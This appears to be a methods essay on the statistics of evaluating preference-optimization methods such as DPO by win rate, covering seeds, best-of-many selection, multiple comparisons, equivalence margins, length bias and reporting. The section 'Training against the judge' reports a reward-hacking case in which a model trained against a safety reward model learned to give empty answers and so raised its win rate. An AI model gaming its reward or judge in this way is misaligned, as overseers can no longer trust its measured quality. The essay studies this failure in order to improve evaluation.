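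Three runs per method can be too few to establish which method is better, as one comparison by Oh and colleagues shows. For Llama 3.2 3B with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had an average win rate of 85.5% (standard deviation 2.9 points) and active selection had 78.5% (standard deviation 5.2 points). The normal formula gives an 88% probability that a new run with random selection would beat one with active selection, but a 95% interval for the 7-point difference in averages runs from about −4 to 18 points. For Qwen3 1.7B, the averages were 85.1% and 66.4% with standard deviations of about 1 point, so three runs were enough to establish a difference.

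Researchers also need to check that their seeds take effect. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained 20 variants of DPO, including DPO itself, with five seeds each and tested them on school mathematics problems. Li later found that the software had not passed the seed to the code that orders the training data. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, so it is unclear what the reported spread between runs measures. After fixing the error, Li retrained five methods three times each, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points. At a larger model size, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

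Repeated runs on one base model still don't show how a method works on others. In Li's experiments, SimPO was 10 points worse than DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2 points better on one with 7 billion. The 2-point lead is only about 1.4 standard errors if the scores are independent, but the 10-point deficit clearly did not carry over to the larger model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data.

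How well the training run goes may also matter more than the objective. Zhang and Ranganath trained models with a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) under four strengths of regularisation, which limits how far a model can move from its starting point. On one dataset, the win rates from weakest to strongest regularisation were 70.5%, 63.9%, 69.4% and 54.6%, whereas theory predicts a steady decline. Across all their variants, the training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did. They suggest trying several seeds, which helps a developer find a good model, but the best run is then a poor estimate of what the method usually produces.

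### Choosing the best of many

Reporting only the best of many settings exaggerates a method's win rate, as in Messing's calculation with 27 variants of a model. Suppose 16 versions of a model have the same true win rate, near 50%, and a researcher evaluates all of them on AlpacaEval. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the best result will exceed the true win rate by about 2.2 points on average. That version would therefore appear about 2 points better than a baseline trained only once, even if the baseline had the same true win rate.

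Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving DPO the same 16 attempts as AdaDPO, so both maximums should be too high by a similar amount. They also report results for all 16 combinations, which are more informative than the best result alone. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of them. If the methods didn't differ and the combinations were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. For raw win rates the count was 9 of 16, about what chance would produce. All 16 comparisons use the same prompts and baseline answers, so the 2% overstates the evidence, but the results show that the length-controlled gain doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

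Choosing settings on the test benchmark is common enough that papers describe it openly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched over three settings at once and, for one analysis, kept the combination with the highest AlpacaEval 1 win rate. AlpacaEval 1 and 2 use the same instructions, so switching versions doesn't provide new prompts. The simplest remedy is to choose settings on one set of prompts and estimate the win rate on another.

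When fresh prompts aren't available, researchers can widen the intervals to allow for the search. Schweisthal and colleagues do this for best-of-k sampling, where a developer must choose k, the number of candidate answers to generate. For each k, they calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single answer, constructed so that all the bounds hold at once with high probability. The developer picks the k with the highest bound, or keeps the single answer if no bound is above zero.

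Comparing many methods creates a similar problem even if nobody tunes anything. If 19 variants are all exactly as good as DPO and a researcher tests each against DPO at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Li applied this correction and found no variant significantly better than DPO. The best, ORPO, was 4.1 points ahead with p = 0.013, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

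Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and never lets an adjusted p-value fall below an earlier one. Chandrahas applied it to all 36 pairs among nine models on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, would have been significant in separate tests but were not after the correction. A paired analysis might separate more of the models, but Chandrahas had only their overall accuracies and so could not compare them question by question.

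### Claims that a method does no harm

A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO because changes to its loss function bring negligible gains. But with five runs per variant and the reported standard deviation of about 2.3 points, a difference must be about 4.5 points for an uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and larger still for the corrected test. Li's data are as consistent with small gains for many variants as with no gain.

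To support a claim of "no loss", researchers must first state the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the whole interval for A's win rate must lie above 48%. The 500-prompt study meets this condition, with an interval from 49.6% to 54.4%. A is therefore not worse by 2 points or more, although the study doesn't show that A is better.

A claim that two methods are practically equal needs a limit on each side of a 50% win rate. The usual test is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that a 90% interval lies within the limits. If the two models are truly equal and each prompt gets one pair of answers, about 860 prompts give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. Equivalence within 2 points takes about 5,350. Finding no significant difference on a benchmark too small to detect a 2-point loss therefore doesn't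 rule out a loss of that size.

On Arena-Hard, with a binomial standard error and a correlation of 0.5, the interval for AdaDPO's change relative to DPO runs from a loss of about 5.7 points to a gain of about 2.9. This result supports a claim of no significant difference, but not a claim that AdaDPO causes no loss.

Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the interval, based on how the result will be used, because afterwards they can always find a margin wide enough to support their claim. A developer who adopts a new method to save computing costs might accept a loss of 3 points, but ten such changes in a row could add up to a much larger loss.

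### Why win rates might be the only measure that preference data support

The problems so far concern how well a study estimates a win rate. Whether the win rate is the right target is a separate matter, on which Zhang and Ranganath take a strong position. Their two conditions, described at the start, require an evaluation based on preference data alone to have the form

score = average of g(P(y beats y₀))

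where the average runs over prompts, the model's answers y and the opponent's answers y₀, and g is any increasing function. If g(p) = p, the score is the ordinary win rate.

The proof starts with a single prompt and one possible answer on each side. In this case, the first condition makes the score g(p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Any realistic comparison is a mixture of such cases, and the second condition makes its score the average of their scores, weighted by how often each case occurs.

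This rules out some measures that papers use. Ranking accuracy, for example, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in a stored dataset, but the model might hardly ever write either answer. DPO's training loss has the same weakness, since it can improve while the win rate falls. Zhang and Ranganath therefore support choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss. Choosing this way makes it more important to use separate prompts for the final test.

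The result still leaves researchers to choose the prompts, the opponent and g, and these choices can change the ranking. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of beating the opponent on each of two equally common prompts, and model B has a 99% chance on one and 15% on the other. The ordinary win rates are 60% for A and 57% for B. If g is the log-odds, B is well ahead, averaging 1.43 against A's 0.41. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds version is equivalent to comparing average rewards, the usual target of RLHF. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under that model one ideal solution is best for every g and every opponent, but the ranking of imperfect models can still depend on both.

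The main dispute is therefore about whether to start from preference data alone. Someone who has only that data and accepts both conditions has to use some form of win rate, but someone who knows more, such as how much better an answer is or whether it could injure a user, has no reason to ignore it. Accepting the second condition is also a substantive choice, because it excludes any measure that gives special weight to a model's worst answers.

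### Longer answers

Model judges tend to pick longer answers, so a training method can raise its win rate by making the model more verbose. Length-controlled win rates use a regression to predict which answer the judge would have picked if both had been equally long. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) says these win rates are meant to reduce the bias towards lengthy responses and encourage concise ones.

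The correction can reverse a result. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, the two older methods rank in opposite orders on both base models:

| Base model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 70.4% | 66.9% | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SimPO | 66.1% | 73.1% | 1,754 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 39.5% | 41.8% | 1,909 |
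| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 37.7% | 44.0% | 1,763 |

UIDPO shows the same pattern. It trails DPO by 2.7 points in raw win rate and leads by 0.8 with length control.

A length-controlled win rate is still a win rate, adjusted for the judge's known preference for longer answers. The adjustment is reasonable if the judge rewards padding. But some prompts need long answers, and a correction that treats all extra length alike may favour a model that leaves out a necessary step. Because the raw and length-controlled win rates measure different things, researchers should choose one as their main measure before seeing the results. Otherwise they have two chances to find a favourable ranking.

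### Training against the judge

A win rate means less when the judge, or a reward model with the same faults, also guided the training. Oh and colleagues used the same judge to label the training data and to evaluate the result. In one run, they trained Gemma 2B with Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety, and inspected 16 answers at intervals:

| Training step | Average length, characters | Empty answers | Win rate according to Beaver |
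|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | not reported |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | not reported |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

One model learned to give empty answers, and its win rate rose. The Beaver reward model may have scored these answers higher because they contain nothing harmful. With DeBERTa, a weaker reward model, some models won over 90% of comparisons while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks dropped by more than 10 points. One of these models answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about an election.

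More data would not expose this failure, because the win rate according to that judge was in fact above 70%. The example does not contradict Zhang and Ranganath's argument, which concerns the preferences of whichever judge the researchers chose. A person comparing an empty answer with a useful one would soon have reversed the result. The failures also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini labelled the data, average benchmark accuracy rose slightly for all three models in the harmlessness tests. These points support using a strong judge that had no part in training, along with a few human verdicts and a separate test of capabilities.

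### Rare but severe failures

Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer 1 time in 1,000. Each such answer can turn at most one win into a loss, so harmful answers lower the model's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, or by 0.05 points if the model would otherwise have won half of those comparisons. An improvement in style could easily offset either drop.

If the model answers each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts once, it has a 45% chance of giving no harmful answers. Detecting a 0.1-point drop in win rate from 50% would take about 2 million prompts. A test that labels each answer as harmful or not needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer.

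One defense of win rates is that researchers choose the prompts, so they can calculate a separate win rate on dangerous requests, where failures are more common. This works for failures that researchers know how to provoke.

Another reply is to choose a different g. With g(p) = log p, a comparison that the model is almost certain to lose counts heavily against it. Suppose a harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being preferred and an ordinary answer has an even chance. The harmful answers then lower the average score as much as a 0.43-point fall in an ordinary win rate would, rather than a 0.05-point fall. AlpacaEval still could not detect an effect that small, and this choice of g requires a judge whose probabilities are accurate very close to zero.

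A high win rate alone can't support a claim that a method makes models safer, because a win rate measures which answers a judge usually prefers. Combining it with a separate limit on harmful answers is a sound way to evaluate a model.

### What to report

A paper could summarise the 500-prompt study like this: "A's model won 52% of comparisons with B's on prompts of this kind (95% interval 49.6% to 54.4%, 500 prompts, four answers per model, ties as half). We trained one model per method, so the interval does not cover variation between training runs." A reader who wants to check or reuse the result needs the following details:

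- Whether the claim concerns two trained models or two training methods, and whether it covers only these prompts or others like them.
- The numbers of prompts, answers per model and verdicts per prompt, and how many answers the researchers discarded and why.
- Separate shares of wins, ties and losses, along with the win rate that counts each tie as half.
- A standard error calculated from prompt-level win rates, or from larger groups if prompts share a template or source.
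- For two methods with a shared baseline, the standard error of the prompt-by-prompt difference and, if possible, a direct comparison between them.
- The number of training runs per method, the result of each, and a check that different seeds produced different models.
- The number of settings and saved versions tried for every method, including the older ones, and the prompts used to choose among them.
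- The number of comparisons made, including unreported ones, and any correction for them.
- For a claim of no loss or equivalence, a margin fixed in advance.
- The judge model, its full instructions and the order of the answers, together with any part the judge played in training and any check against human verdicts.
- Raw and length-controlled win rates, average answer lengths, and which of the two measures the researchers chose as the main one beforehand.
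- Results of separate tests for lost capabilities and for harmful answers.
- A file with every verdict, labelled by prompt, answer, judge and training run.
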